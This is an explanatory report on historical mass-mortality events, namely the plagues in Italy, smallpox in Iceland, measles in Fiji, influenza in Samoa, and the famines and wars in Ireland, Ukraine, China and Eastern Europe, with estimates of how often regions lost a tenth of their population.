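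Alfani collected burial records for 83 communities in northern Italy and found that only five escaped plague in the seventeenth century. Villages suffered as badly as cities, and a typical outbreak killed 30% to 40% of people. The north lost about 2 million of its 6.5 million people, nearly all of them in 1630. In the Kingdom of Naples, the plague of 1656–57 killed between 30% and 43% of people, though the upper figure may be too high. It devastated almost everything around Naples, but Terra d'Otranto, in the heel of Italy, escaped entirely.

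An epidemic in 1599 killed an estimated 9% of Spain's population, just short of the 10% threshold. Another, in 1651–54, killed about 45% of Barcelona's population but spared most of central, northern and western Spain.

A calculation shows how strong this averaging is. Suppose a country has 100 equal districts, each with a 2% chance of losing a fifth of its people in any five-year window. Each district then averages 0.4 such disasters per century. For the country to lose a tenth of its people, at least 50 districts must have a disaster in the same window. The chance of that is less than one in $10^{50}$ if the disasters are independent, but 2%, the same as for a single district, if one cause strikes all the districts together. The frequency for a large region therefore depends almost entirely on how often something strikes everywhere at once, and the separate records of its districts are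 of very little use for estimating that.

Small regions are more vulnerable than large ones to losing a tenth of their people. Iceland's first census, in 1703, counted about 50,000 people, and smallpox killed at least a fifth of them within a few years. Famine after the Laki eruption of 1783 killed about a fifth of the population.

Even small regions can have few disasters, however. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study of Gibraltar from 1825 and Malta from 1827, two crowded ports with poor sanitation and good records. Few events in either place counted as a crisis or worse, and the 1918 influenza in Malta did not. Death rates in much of Europe were falling by then, and the study starts too late to include Gibraltar's worst yellow fever outbreak, in 1804.

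### Before written records, and the Seshat database

Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates as a rough index of prehistoric population. More people leave behind more charcoal, bone and seeds, so a period with few dated remains may have had few inhabitants. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 16 regions over 30,000 years and found 154 downturns, periods in which the index fell below the range that steady growth would produce.

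In many of these downturns, the population fell by at least a tenth. Depth is measured by "resistance", which equals $(1-d)/(1+d)$ for a fall of a share $d$, so a fall of a tenth gives 0.82. The median resistance for downturns with climatic causes is 0.65, which corresponds to a fall of about 21%.

The median downturn lasted 98 years, which is too long to show whether a region lost a tenth of its people in any five. A fall of 21% spread evenly over 50 years is only about 2.3% in each five. The data could also easily miss a sudden loss like Finland's in the 1690s. If a region lost a fifth of its people in one year and then grew by 1% a year, it would be back to about its old size in 22 years, and the curve might show nothing. Radiocarbon dates carry errors of decades. Riris and colleagues also pooled dates from the same site that lay within 50 radiocarbon years of each other, and excluded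 any downturn of ten years or less.

The 154 downturns also can't be used to estimate how often slower declines happened. The sample excludes studies that found no downturn, so regions without one are missing from the denominator.

The historical databank Seshat has a crisis database covering 168 cases from prehistory to the industrial age. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) analyses these cases and concludes that there is no typical crisis, because consequences such as epidemics and civil war do not occur together in any predictable way. To show how often regions lost a tenth of their people, the database would need to record how many people each society lost and how quickly. The public version has a field for decline, but the entry for the abandonment of Cahokia, a Native American city on the Mississippi, between 1200 and 1250 is only "P", for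 present. The data for *Navigating Polycrisis* (Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) use similar codes for present, absent, inferred and unknown, so declines of 3% and 60% would get the same code. The database also includes only periods of high stress, so the share of cases with a decline would not show how many declines occurred per century.

### Rates per region-century

The table therefore uses the written series. It counts net population falls of at least a tenth within five years, and lists regions from largest to smallest by population around 1700.

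| Region | Years | Population at start and end | Falls | Region-centuries | Falls per region-century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1740–1950 | 25 million to 42 million | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Northern Italy | 1600–1700 | 6.5 million to 6.7 million | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| England | 1541–1950 | 2.8 million to 41 million | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Southern Italy | 1600–1700 | 3.3 million to 3.3 million | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
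| Sweden | 1750–1950 | 1.8 million to 7 million | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Finland | 1647–1950 | 0.4 million to 4 million | 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Iceland | 1703–1950 | 50,000 to 140,000 | at least 2 | 2.5 | at least 0.8 |

The English figures exclude Wales and Monmouthshire. Shaw-Taylor (2025) only recently published five-yearly estimates for those areas, in *The Population of England and Wales*. If Moore is right about the 1550s, England had one fall of at least a tenth, and its rate is 0.24.

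The two Italian rows are in the table because of their plagues, so their rates are far too high to apply to other centuries. Without them and tiny Iceland, there is one fall in 11.2 region-centuries, or about 0.09 per region-century. By the usual Poisson calculation, a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.002 to 0.5. The starting date matters just as much. If the English series began two centuries earlier, it would include the Black Death, and if the Finnish one began in 1750, there would be no falls.

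The pre-1950 rate of 0.09 falls per region-century happens to be close to the rate since 1950, when places with more than 100,000 people had 12 falls in about 125 region-centuries. But deaths clearly account for only one or two of those 12, a rate of about 0.01. Deadly falls have probably become much less common, though the older figure comes from four European countries and one Finnish winter.

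## How do epidemics kill a tenth of a region?

An epidemic kills a tenth of a region if enough people catch the disease and enough of them die:

$$\text{share killed} = \text{share infected} \times \text{share of the infected who die}$$

To kill a tenth of a region's population, a disease that infects half the people must kill a fifth of those infected, and one that infects nine in ten must kill 11%. A disease that kills fewer than a tenth of the people who catch it can't reach the threshold by itself, even if it infects everyone. Measles and influenza normally kill a few per cent of patients at most, but both have killed more than a tenth of an island's people within months, because the fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) depends on the society as well as the germ.

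How many people catch a disease depends on how many are immune and on $R_0$, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If nobody starts out immune, everyone mixes freely and nobody changes their behaviour, the share $z$ who eventually catch the disease satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}.$$

If no one is immune and everyone mixes evenly, a disease with an $R_0$ of 1.5 eventually infects 58% of the population, and one with an $R_0$ of 3.5 infects 97%. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) cites values of about 1.5 for bacterial dysentery, below 4 for the 1918 influenza, 3.5 to 6 for smallpox and 12.5 to 18 for measles. Smallpox or measles would therefore infect almost everyone in such a population. Real epidemics infect fewer people, because some are immune, live too far away or avoid the sick.

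### Smallpox in Iceland, 1707–09

Smallpox reached Iceland in June 1707, when a ship brought a family the clothes of a relative who had died of the disease at sea. *What is the case fatality rate of smallpox?* (Schneider and Davenport, 2025) estimates that the disease killed about 13,300 people over two years, or 26% of the 50,358 counted in the 1703 census. The surviving death records cover only 59% of the population, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the other districts had the same death rate. A letter from the time puts the loss at 25%.

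Iceland had too few people to keep smallpox circulating. The previous epidemic had ended in 1672, so nobody under 35 was immune. Schneider and Davenport estimate that between 66% and 74% of Icelanders could catch the disease, and assume that 75% to 90% of those did. The two extremes of their range are

$$0.50 \times 0.53 \approx 0.66 \times 0.40 \approx 0.26.$$

So half to two-thirds of the population fell ill, and 40% to 53% of the sick died. *How deadly was smallpox?*, a later summary of the work, raises the fatality range to 43% to 55%.

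In Sweden, smallpox killed only 8% to 10% of the people it infected. At the death rates of 1776–1800, about 7% of Swedes would die of smallpox, nearly all of them as children. If the disease had killed 30% of patients, the top of the usual textbook range, only about 23% of Swedes could ever have caught it, and most adults would still have been at risk. But adults almost never died of smallpox, so nearly everyone must have had it in childhood, and most must have survived.

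Schneider and Davenport mainly attribute the fivefold difference to care. A Swedish child with smallpox usually had healthy, immune parents. In Iceland whole households fell ill together, leaving nobody to fetch water, cook or milk the cows. The Icelandic strain may also have been deadlier, but there is no sign that the Copenhagen outbreak it came from was unusually severe. Age also mattered, because smallpox was more dangerous for older adults than for older children.

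The formula also leaves out people who die because of an epidemic without catching the disease. About 11% of Icelanders appear to have died of other causes in 1707, perhaps three times the normal rate. Adding these deaths to those from smallpox gives nearly 19,000, which may be why *Vaccination*, a nineteenth-century medical report, puts the smallpox toll at 18,000.

### Measles in Fiji, 1875

Measles came to Fiji in January 1875 on HMS *Dido*, a British warship bringing home Cakobau, the king who had just ceded the islands to Britain. *Epidemics in Fiji's history* (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, 2023) describes how officials let infected passengers land without quarantine. Ten days later the new government called a meeting of about 70 chiefs from the interior of the main island. Some of the government's party had measles, and the chiefs carried it home. The first official warning came a month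 after the ship arrived, and quarantine rules followed two weeks later.

According to the official figure, measles killed 40,000 people in Fiji, a quarter of the population, within about four months. Halter and colleagues, drawing on the work of the demographer Norma McArthur, think the toll was probably between 30,000 and 40,000. Fiji had not yet held a census, so the share who died is less certain than Iceland's. The official figures imply a starting population of about 160,000, and 30,000 deaths would be 19% of that.

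About a fifth of the Fijians who caught measles must have died, even if everyone caught it. *Epidemiological characteristics and public health responses against measles in the Ottoman empire* reports that measles killed 26 of every 1,000 patients in the United States in 1912–16. Hunger was one reason for the difference. In many Fijian villages almost nobody was well enough to bring in food, nurse the sick or dig graves, and many chiefs who might have organised help died early.

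Measles also weakens the immune system, which lets other infections kill people who have survived the rash. A measles epidemic killed 13% of the population of Rotuma, a small island north of Fiji, in 1911. The deaths came in two peaks, the first from measles alone and the second from measles with diarrhoea. Cant, Shanks and colleagues (2024) modelled the epidemic in *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* and found this pattern consistent with damaged immunity.

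Mass illness doesn't always have this effect. In 1846 measles infected more than three-quarters of the 7,782 people in the Faroe Islands, another isolated population, but killed fewer than 200. Stored food and less dysentery may partly explain why a smaller share died there than in Fiji.

First epidemics killed 20% to 70% of some Pacific island populations, while later ones killed far fewer. To find out why, Penman and colleagues modeled three new diseases arriving on an island of 1,000 people. Acquired immunity could explain the drop without any genetic change, especially if the fatality rate falls as more people become immune. Natural selection could explain it only if protective genes were already common on many separate islands, which is unlikely. Iceland also counts against the inherited weakness that many Europeans at the time blamed for the Pacific deaths, since Icelanders were of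 European descent and had been exposed to smallpox many times.

### Influenza in the two Samoas, 1918

Western Samoa, under New Zealand's military government, lost about a fifth of its people to influenza in late 1918. American Samoa, about 50 kilometres away and under the US Navy, lost nobody. The islanders shared a language and customs, married across the border and depended on some of the same ships, so the two territories make an unusually good natural experiment. However, American Samoa was much smaller, with about 8,000 people, and had less trade.

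The steamer *Talune* brought influenza to Western Samoa on 7 November 1918. Officials counted 38,178 Samoans before the epidemic and 30,636 after it, a loss of 7,542, or 20%. Some thought the true toll was nearer 8,500, because deaths stayed high after December. But the count before the epidemic was probably too high, and nobody checked the death returns for duplicates. Working back from the 1921 census gives a toll of about 5,900, or 16%, which is still well above a tenth.

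By the official count, the epidemic killed 30% of men, 22% of women and 11% of children. Influenza usually kills infants and the old, but this strain killed many young adults who would otherwise have farmed and cared for the sick, and food shortages followed.

American Samoa's governor, John Poyer, read about the pandemic in the newspapers and ordered a quarantine at the end of October, without waiting for Washington. On 3 November, a steamer arrived from San Francisco after 14 cases and one death on board. *Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) describes how Poyer's staff isolated two sick passengers, held others for five days and kept everyone else on the ship. Later that month Poyer banned travel from Western Samoa. The navy had too few men to watch every beach, so Samoan chiefs organised boat patrols that sent all arrivals to the one legal port.

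Western Samoa's government had no such quarantine, and it never replied when three doctors and almost thirty trained assistants in American Samoa offered to come and help. McLane attributes the difference in outcomes mainly to Poyer's freedom to act quickly and to the authority that American Samoa's chiefs still had. Western Samoa had a stronger trading lobby and had given its chiefs less power.

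The rest of the South Pacific supports the case for quarantine. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 territories. Four had a strict quarantine that held every arrival under observation. All four delayed influenza or kept it out, and each lost less than 1% of its people. Fiji and Tahiti let passengers without symptoms land immediately, and both had epidemics. Like Western Samoa, Tahiti and Nauru lost more than a tenth of their people (19% and 16%).

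The two Samoas show that quarantine can keep everyone from being infected, but not how many deaths better care would have prevented once influenza had arrived. Fiji provides some evidence about that. The same ship brought influenza to Fiji a week after bringing it to Western Samoa, and in some villages almost everyone fell ill, yet only about 5% of Fijians died.

Delaying an epidemic may reduce deaths even if the disease eventually arrives. When influenza reached American Samoa in 1920, officials recorded no deaths from it. The virus may have become milder, or exposure to earlier influenza may have given people some protection. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (2012) favours the second explanation, because later epidemics still killed more than 3% of people on some extremely isolated islands.

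### Plague in northern Italy, 1629–31

Northern Italy lost 31% of its people to plague, even though it had many trading cities and centuries of experience with the disease. Unlike measles, plague is deadly even when care doesn't break down. Without antibiotics, bubonic plague kills about 50 to 60% of patients. At those rates, a 31% loss implies that plague infected between half and about 60% of the population.

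War and hunger helped the plague reach so many people. Soldiers fighting in the Thirty Years' War carried it to Milan in October 1629, and French troops soon brought it to Piedmont, according to *Bioarchaeological insights into the last plague of Imola (1630–1632)*. Typhus and famine had already weakened the population.

Crowding had caused a separate epidemic in Milan a few months earlier. Thousands of starving peasants had come to the city. In May 1629 the authorities confined all beggars to the lazaretto, a quarantine hospital, even though the city's health board had warned against it. *Milan's forgotten epidemic of summer 1629* reports that 70 to 80 people a day were soon dying there of a disease that wasn't plague. In June the authorities released the stronger inmates, and the disease spread through Milan.

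Italian cities had some of the best health boards in Europe, but quarantine was much harder there than on an island. Venice lost 28% of its people in 1575–77 and 33% in 1630–32, according to *High Throughput, Multiplexed Pathogen Detection Authenticates Plague Waves in Medieval Venice, Italy*.

### COVID-19 and other modern epidemics

COVID-19 killed about 1% of the population in the worst-hit countries, a tenth of the threshold. Excess deaths are the best measure, because official counts missed many victims. *The Impact and Progression of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Bulgaria* explains, for example, that 95% of the country's confirmed COVID-19 deaths happened in hospitals, so few people who died at home were counted.

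*Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* puts the highest excess death rates for 2020 and 2021 combined at 521 per 100,000 people in Bulgaria and 447 in Lesotho. These appear to be yearly averages, since Bulgaria's rate for 2021 alone was 698. If so, excess deaths over the two years equaled 1.0% of Bulgaria's population and 0.9% of Lesotho's. The study also estimates 15.9 million excess deaths worldwide, or 0.2% of humanity.

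| Epidemic | Starting population | Deaths | Share killed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague, northern Italy, 1629–31 | 6.5 million | 2 million | 31% | about 2 years |
| Smallpox, Iceland, 1707–09 | 50,358 | 13,300 | 26% | 2 years |
| Measles, Fiji, 1875 | about 160,000 | 30,000–40,000 | 19–25% | 4 months |
| Influenza, Western Samoa, 1918 | 37,000–38,000 | 5,900–8,500 | 16–22% | a few months |
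| COVID-19, Bulgaria, 2020–21 | 6.9 million | about 72,000 | 1.0% | 2 years |

COVID-19 spread widely enough that it could have killed a tenth of a country's population if its fatality rate had been much higher. Even before vaccines, it killed around 1% of infected people or fewer, averaged across all ages. Most of the dead were old, so enough working-age adults stayed healthy to run farms, hospitals and power stations.

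The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed about 40% of known patients, but it infected too few people to kill a large share of the population. About 11,300 people died in three countries, or 0.05% of their roughly 23 million inhabitants. Ebola patients are rarely infectious before they have symptoms, which makes it easier to find and isolate them. People also change their behaviour when they are frightened, so a high fatality rate tends to reduce infections if the disease spreads slowly enough for people to react.

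HIV kills almost everyone who goes without treatment, but slowly, typically after about ten years. In the early 2000s, about a quarter of adults in Botswana, Lesotho and Eswatini carried the virus. At the peak, yearly death rates in these countries were very roughly 10 per 1,000 above their earlier level. Over five years, that adds up to about 5% of the population, probably the closest any country has come in recent decades to losing a tenth of its people to disease.

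Several changes since 1918 also keep losses down. Vaccines prevent many infections, and antibiotics treat plague and the bacterial pneumonia that often follows influenza. Constant travel spreads new diseases faster, but it also exposes people to common infections in childhood, which leaves few places as vulnerable as Fiji was to measles. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) found the same trend in 117 epidemics, with death rates falling as more time passed since a society's first peaceful contact with outsiders.

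### What a new pathogen would need

To kill a tenth of a large modern region's population within five years, a new disease would have to infect most people there and kill at least 10% to 20% of those infected. Most people would have to lack immunity at the start, and the disease would have to spread through most districts before vaccines, treatment or changes in behaviour could stop it. COVID-19 vaccines arrived about a year after the virus, so a slower epidemic would give people more time to defend themselves.

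A disease with a lower fatality rate could reach the threshold if care and food supplies collapsed. Suppose it infects half the population and kills 5% of patients who get ordinary care. If a breakdown makes it four times as deadly, somewhat less than the difference between Sweden and Iceland, the loss is

$$0.5 \times (4 \times 0.05) = 10\%.$$

Nobody knows whether a modern region would have a multiplier that large. Hospitals and stored food would help, but cities depend on workers to keep water, electricity and deliveries running, while few Icelandic farms relied on such services. None of the post-1950 epidemics described here made most working-age adults in a large country seriously ill within the same few weeks.

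Closing borders can still work for some places. Seven countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021. Six were islands or groups of islands: Taiwan, Japan, New Zealand, Iceland, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda. The seventh was Mongolia. By 2009 commercial flights reached nearly every Pacific territory, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* calls timely quarantine unrealistic for most of these territories. Closing the outer border of a large continental region would be much harder, and it would do little once the disease was spreading inside.

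## How have famines and wars killed a tenth of a region?

Famine or war killed at least a tenth of the population within five years in Ireland, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Poland and Timor-Leste, and about a tenth in Rwanda. China's great famine of 1959–61 killed well under a tenth of the country's people, but more than a tenth in some provinces. This section treats hunger and violence together because in most of these cases a government or an army took people's food, stopped them from leaving, or both.

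### How a famine kills

A famine begins when many people lose their food or the income to buy it. They eat less, then sell or slaughter their animals and eat the seed for next year's crop, which makes the next harvest worse. When nothing is left, families leave home to look for work or relief, and crowd into towns, camps and poorhouses. Hunger weakens their resistance to infection, and crowding and dirty water spread disease, which usually kills more people than starvation.

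Ireland went through most of these steps. Potato blight arrived in autumn 1845 and destroyed about a third of that year's crop, then nearly all of the next year's. In *Ireland's Great Famine*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda estimates that about three million people, the poorest third of the country, lived almost entirely on potatoes. An adult man ate 4 to 5 kilos a day. Potatoes were already the cheapest food, so when they failed, the poor had nothing cheaper to switch to.

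The British government, which ruled Ireland, first offered paid work on public projects. By spring 1847 the scheme employed 700,000 people, but the wages were too low and the work exposed underfed, badly clothed men to the winter. Soup kitchens then fed up to three million people a day, and deaths seem to have fallen. When food prices dropped that summer, the government left relief mainly to local workhouses, where about a quarter of the famine's victims died. Across the country, typhus, typhoid fever and dysentery killed far more people than starvation did.

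Ó Gráda estimates that the Great Irish Famine killed about one million people, an eighth of the population. This is an informed guess, because Ireland did not yet register deaths. EBSCO's *Great Irish Famine* gives 700,000 to one million, and a textbook from Macmillan gives up to 1.5 million. With a starting population of 8.25 million, these estimates imply that between 8% and 18% died. The first people starved in autumn 1846 and the last badly hit areas recovered around 1851, so nearly all the deaths fit within five years. Some western counties lost a quarter of their people, while Down and Wexford, on the east coast, lost very few. The Irish famine of 1740–41 killed a larger share of a much smaller population.

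About as many people emigrated as died. Macmillan counts one million emigrants between 1845 and 1851, and EBSCO about 1.75 million between 1845 and 1850. The lower figure fits the population totals better. According to Pocketmags' *The Great Hunger*, the population fell by about 1.75 million to just over 6.5 million, and famine deaths account for one million of that loss. If 1.75 million people had also emigrated, births would have had to exceed ordinary deaths by a million in the middle of a famine. Emigration saved lives, because most emigrants survived the crossing and left more food for those who stayed. But the landless poor, who were most likely to die, could not afford the fare.

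### The famine threshold as a yearly death rate

Governments and aid agencies now use a death rate to help decide when hunger has become famine. Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC (2025), an area is in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. Over a year, that death rate adds up to

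$$\frac{2}{10{,}000} \times 365 = 7.3\%.$$

At 7.3% a year, a tenth of the population dies in about 16 months, or about 17 if daily deaths fall as the population shrinks. The time also depends on which deaths count. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning network, refers to deaths from starvation or from malnutrition and disease, but surveys often count all deaths. If the 7.3% includes 1% who would have died each year anyway, famine takes 19 months to kill a tenth of the population.

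Few famines stay that severe across a whole region for that long. Ireland's famine killed one million people over five years, an average of about 0.7 per 10,000 people a day, which is a third of the IPC's rate. An area can also meet the IPC's definition of famine while losing far less than a tenth of its population, because three months at two deaths per 10,000 people a day kills less than 2%.

### Why access to food matters

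In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose their "entitlement" to food, meaning the food they can get by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it as aid. This can happen even when a region has enough food for everyone. If a farm labourer's wage falls by a quarter while the price of rice triples, he can buy only a quarter as much rice as before:

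$$\frac{0.75}{3} = 0.25$$

One of Sen's main examples was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 2 to 3 million of some 60 million people. As Meng, Qian and Yared note in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015), Sen found that rural labourers in the stricken areas could not afford food from places with a surplus.

Harvests still matter, since Ireland did lose most of the food its poor depended on. But Sen's argument helps explain why market famines usually kill less than a tenth of a population. High prices hurt people who buy food, but those who grow it or have secure wages can still eat. Bengal lost at most 5% of its population. In the Soviet Union and China, by contrast, the state took food by force from the people who produced it, and they were most of the population.

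### Ukraine and Kazakhstan, 1930–34

In 1929 Joseph Stalin's government began forcing Soviet peasants onto collective farms and taking much of what they produced. Ukraine delivered 62% of its original grain quota in 1932. That November, the authorities ordered officials to take meat and potatoes from farms that had fallen short, take back grain that peasants had already earned, and blacklist villages, cutting off their deliveries of goods. In December they authorised the seizure of seed grain. On 22 January 1933 Moscow banned peasants from leaving Ukraine and the neighbouring Kuban region to look for food.

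Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues (2020), in *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses*, estimate that Ukraine had 3.9 million excess deaths in 1932–34, or 13.3% of its mid-1933 population. Other estimates range from 2.6 million to 5 million, or roughly 9% to 17%. Six of Ukraine's eight regions lost at least a tenth of their people. Kyiv province lost 20%, while Donetsk lost 5%. The countryside lost 16% and the towns 4%, according to the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Total Direct Famine Losses in Ukraine by Region, 1932-1934*. Wolowyna, Plokhy and colleagues, in *Regional variations of 1932–34 famine losses in Ukraine*, estimate that the famine also prevented 600,000 births, which they count separately from deaths.

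Historians disagree about how much of this was deliberate. Mark Tauger argues that drought, heavy rain, plant disease and insects ruined the harvests of 1931 and 1932, and that policy only worsened a natural disaster. Levchuk and colleagues reply that bad weather also played a major part in Ukraine's famine of 1921–23, which killed only about 1.2% of the population. They think the later famine was deadlier because repression was harsher, possibly because of nationality.

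Some of Levchuk and colleagues' best evidence comes from Russia, which lost 3.2% of its people overall but 21% in the Volga German republic. In 1933 one mainly German district there recorded 211 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with 29 in one Russian district. They also found that the amount of grain taken per rural resident in 1932 did not match the pattern of deaths. This is weaker evidence, because even a small collection can leave people with nothing after a bad harvest. Poor weather probably reduced the crop, but officials made the shortage much deadlier by seizing other food and closing the border.

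In Kazakhstan most of the victims were nomads who lived off their herds. The government tried to settle them on collective farms while taking their animals to feed the cities. Ohayon (2012) identifies the livestock seizures and grain collections as the main cause of the famine. About 90% of the republic's livestock died or disappeared, and nomads without herds had no other way to get food.

Cameron (2016), in *The Kazakh Famine of 1930-33*, estimates that the famine killed 1.5 million people, about a quarter of the republic's population, including more than a third of all Kazakhs. Global Voices' *From Kazakhstan, A Tale of Famine and Flight* (2017) gives a range of 1 million to 2.3 million deaths in a population of 6.2 million, so even the lowest estimate is 16% of the population.

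More than 1.1 million people also left Kazakhstan between 1931 and 1933, some of them for China. The nomads knew the old migration routes, so they could escape more easily than Ukrainian peasants could. A loss this large can therefore happen without a closed border.

### China, 1958–62

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China quickly. The government moved peasants into communes, closed the grain markets and sent millions of farm workers to make iron and steel. Local officials exaggerated their harvests so much that the government thought the food problem was solved and told farmers to plant less grain.

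Peng (1987), in *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*, reports that the area under grain was 14% smaller in 1959 than before. The harvest was 25 million tons smaller than in 1957, but the state collected 19 million tons more. Its share of the crop rose from roughly 25% to about 40%, though it sold some of the grain back to the countryside. Peng concludes that Sen's argument explains only part of the famine, because production had also fallen.

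Meng and colleagues calculate that even after these collections, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death. People starved because some places had far less than others. Death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person, which Meng and colleagues attribute to quotas that the government based on past harvests and could not easily change.

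A simple example shows how such quotas could hurt productive provinces most. Suppose the state expects 300 kilos of grain per person in one province and 220 in another, and sets its quotas to leave 200 in each. If both harvests then fall by 30%, the amounts left are

$$300 \times 0.7 - 100 = 110 \quad\text{and}\quad 220 \times 0.7 - 20 = 134.$$

The more productive province ends up with less to eat. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths. The economist Hiroyuki Kasahara attributes 12% to grain exports, although the two shares may overlap because the exported grain came from the same collections.

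Estimates of the death toll across China range from 16.5 million to 45 million, or about 3% to 7% of the population, so all of them are below a tenth. In *China's Great Famine*, the journalist Yang Jisheng puts the toll at 36 million, or 5.5%.

Sichuan lost more than a tenth of its population in the Great Leap Forward famine. Its registered death rate rose from 12 per 1,000 in 1957 to 25 in 1958, 47 in 1959 and 54 in 1960. Peng's figures add up to excess deaths of 11% over the five years 1958–62. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao’s Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* gives a toll of 10.3 million, about 15% of the province's roughly 70 million people. Yet 54 deaths per 1,000 in a year is only 1.5 per 10,000 a day, so by the registered figures, Sichuan as a whole would not have met the IPC's death rate for famine even in its worst year.

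The eastern province of Anhui probably lost an even larger share. The World Peace Foundation's figure of 7 million deaths is about a fifth of the province's 33 million people. The provincial registers imply only about 2 million deaths, or 6%, but Peng cites an estimate that registers across China missed about a third of deaths. Correcting for that would raise Anhui's toll to nearly 10%, and most later estimates are well above that. Cao and Yang found in *Grain, Local Politics, and the Making of Mao's Famine in Wuwei, 1958–1961* (2015) that about 245,000 people died in Wuwei, one of the worst-hit counties, which was a quarter of its population.

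Unusually for a famine, most of China's victims died of starvation rather than disease. The government prevented peasants from moving, which limited the spread of infection, and earlier health campaigns had made epidemics less common. According to the London Review of Books, most of the deaths came between January and April 1960, after the stored grain had run out and before the new crops were ready.

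### How wars kill

Battle alone rarely kills a tenth of a population, because most people aren't soldiers. France had one of the heaviest military tolls of any country in the First World War, losing about 1.4 million soldiers, or 3.5% of its population. Paraguay may have lost a far larger share in its war of 1864–70, but historians dispute the figures. When a war does kill a tenth of a population, it is usually because the war spreads hunger and disease or because one side sets out to kill civilians. People fleeing a war can also shrink a region's population, but they count toward the toll only if they die.

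During the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, commanders could not reliably pay or feed their armies, so soldiers took grain, seed and animals from German villages. Peasants fled to walled towns and left their fields unsown. Plague and typhus then spread among refugees and troops. Germany had 16 to 20 million people in 1618, and estimates of the net decline by 1648 range from about 15% to 35%.

The losses were concentrated in the 1630s. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 35% decline would have been only about 7% in each five-year window. In Württemberg, in the south-west, the population fell from more than 400,000 in 1634, when imperial troops won the nearby battle of Nördlingen, to around 100,000 in 1639. Many of the missing had fled, but plague and hunger killed so many that deaths alone almost certainly reached a tenth of the population. The records are too poor to tell whether the same was true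 of Germany as a whole.

In German-occupied Eastern Europe, deliberate killing was the main cause. Belarus had about 9.2 million people in 1941, and between 1.6 million and 2.2 million died there over the next three years. The lower figure includes about 700,000 Soviet prisoners of war, whom the German army mostly starved in camps. German forces and their helpers also murdered at least 500,000 Jews and killed more than 300,000 other people in raids against partisans, often burning whole villages.

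Many of the prisoners came from other parts of the Soviet Union, so they were never part of Belarus's population. Without them, the lower estimate of the toll is about 900,000, or just under 10%. Counting Belarusian soldiers who died elsewhere and civilians who died of hunger and disease would bring the loss above a tenth. Poland is a clearer case. It had about 35 million people in 1939 and lost between 5.6 million and 6 million of them, including about 3 million Jews.

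In Timor-Leste, the Indonesian army caused a famine by controlling where people could live. Indonesia invaded in December 1975, and much of the population fled to the mountains with the resistance. Over the next three years, Indonesian forces bombed and surrounded these areas and destroyed crops and livestock. They then put people who surrendered into camps, where they had little food and could not go far enough to farm. Large-scale international aid did not arrive until late 1979.

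Timor-Leste's truth commission estimated that the conflict there caused at least 102,800 deaths between 1974 and 1999. About 18,600 people were killed or disappeared, and 84,200 died of hunger and illness, mostly in the late 1970s. That suggests that at least roughly 85,000 people died in 1975–79, or 13% of a population of about 650,000. The highest estimates for those years are around 200,000 deaths.

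Rwanda's genocide was the fastest of these losses. In about 100 days from April 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed most of the country's Tutsi minority, along with Hutu who opposed the killing. Local officials organised the search for victims, and men at roadblocks checked identity cards, which stated each person's ethnic group. Most of the killers used machetes, clubs and other simple weapons.

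Estimates of the number killed run from 500,000 to the Rwandan government's figure of 1.07 million. The population had grown to about 7.8 million by then, so a tenth was 780,000. A middle estimate of 700,000 deaths is 9% of the population. That is 7,000 deaths a day, or nine for every 10,000 people, more than four times the IPC's death-rate threshold for famine.

Several hundred thousand Rwandans then fled to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, within a few days in July, and about 50,000 of them died in the first month, mostly of cholera and dysentery. Adding these deaths and the tens of thousands of people the victorious rebel army killed brings the total very close to a tenth of the population.

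### What the worst cases have in common

The table counts deaths alone, except for Germany, where only the net decline is available.

| Region | Starting population | Deaths | Share killed | Duration | At least a tenth in five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1618–48 | 16–20 million | unknown | net fall of 15–35% | 30 years | Unclear |
| Ireland, 1846–51 | 8.25 million | 0.7–1.5 million | 8–18% | about 5 years | Yes, except at the lowest estimates |
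| Kazakhstan, 1930–33 | 6.2 million | 1–2.3 million | 16–37% | about 4 years | Yes |
| Ukraine, 1932–34 | about 30 million | 2.6–5 million | 9–17% | under 3 years | Yes, except at the lowest estimates |
| Poland, 1939–45 | 35 million | 5.6–6 million | 16–17% | under 6 years | Yes |
| Belarus, 1941–44 | 9.2 million | 1.6–2.2 million | 17–24% | 3 years | Yes |
| China, 1959–61 | about 655 million | 16.5–45 million | 3–7% | 3 years | No |
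| Sichuan, 1958–62 | about 70 million | 7.5–10.3 million | 11–15% | 5 years | Yes |
| Anhui, 1958–62 | about 33 million | 2–7 million | 6–21% | 5 years | Probably |
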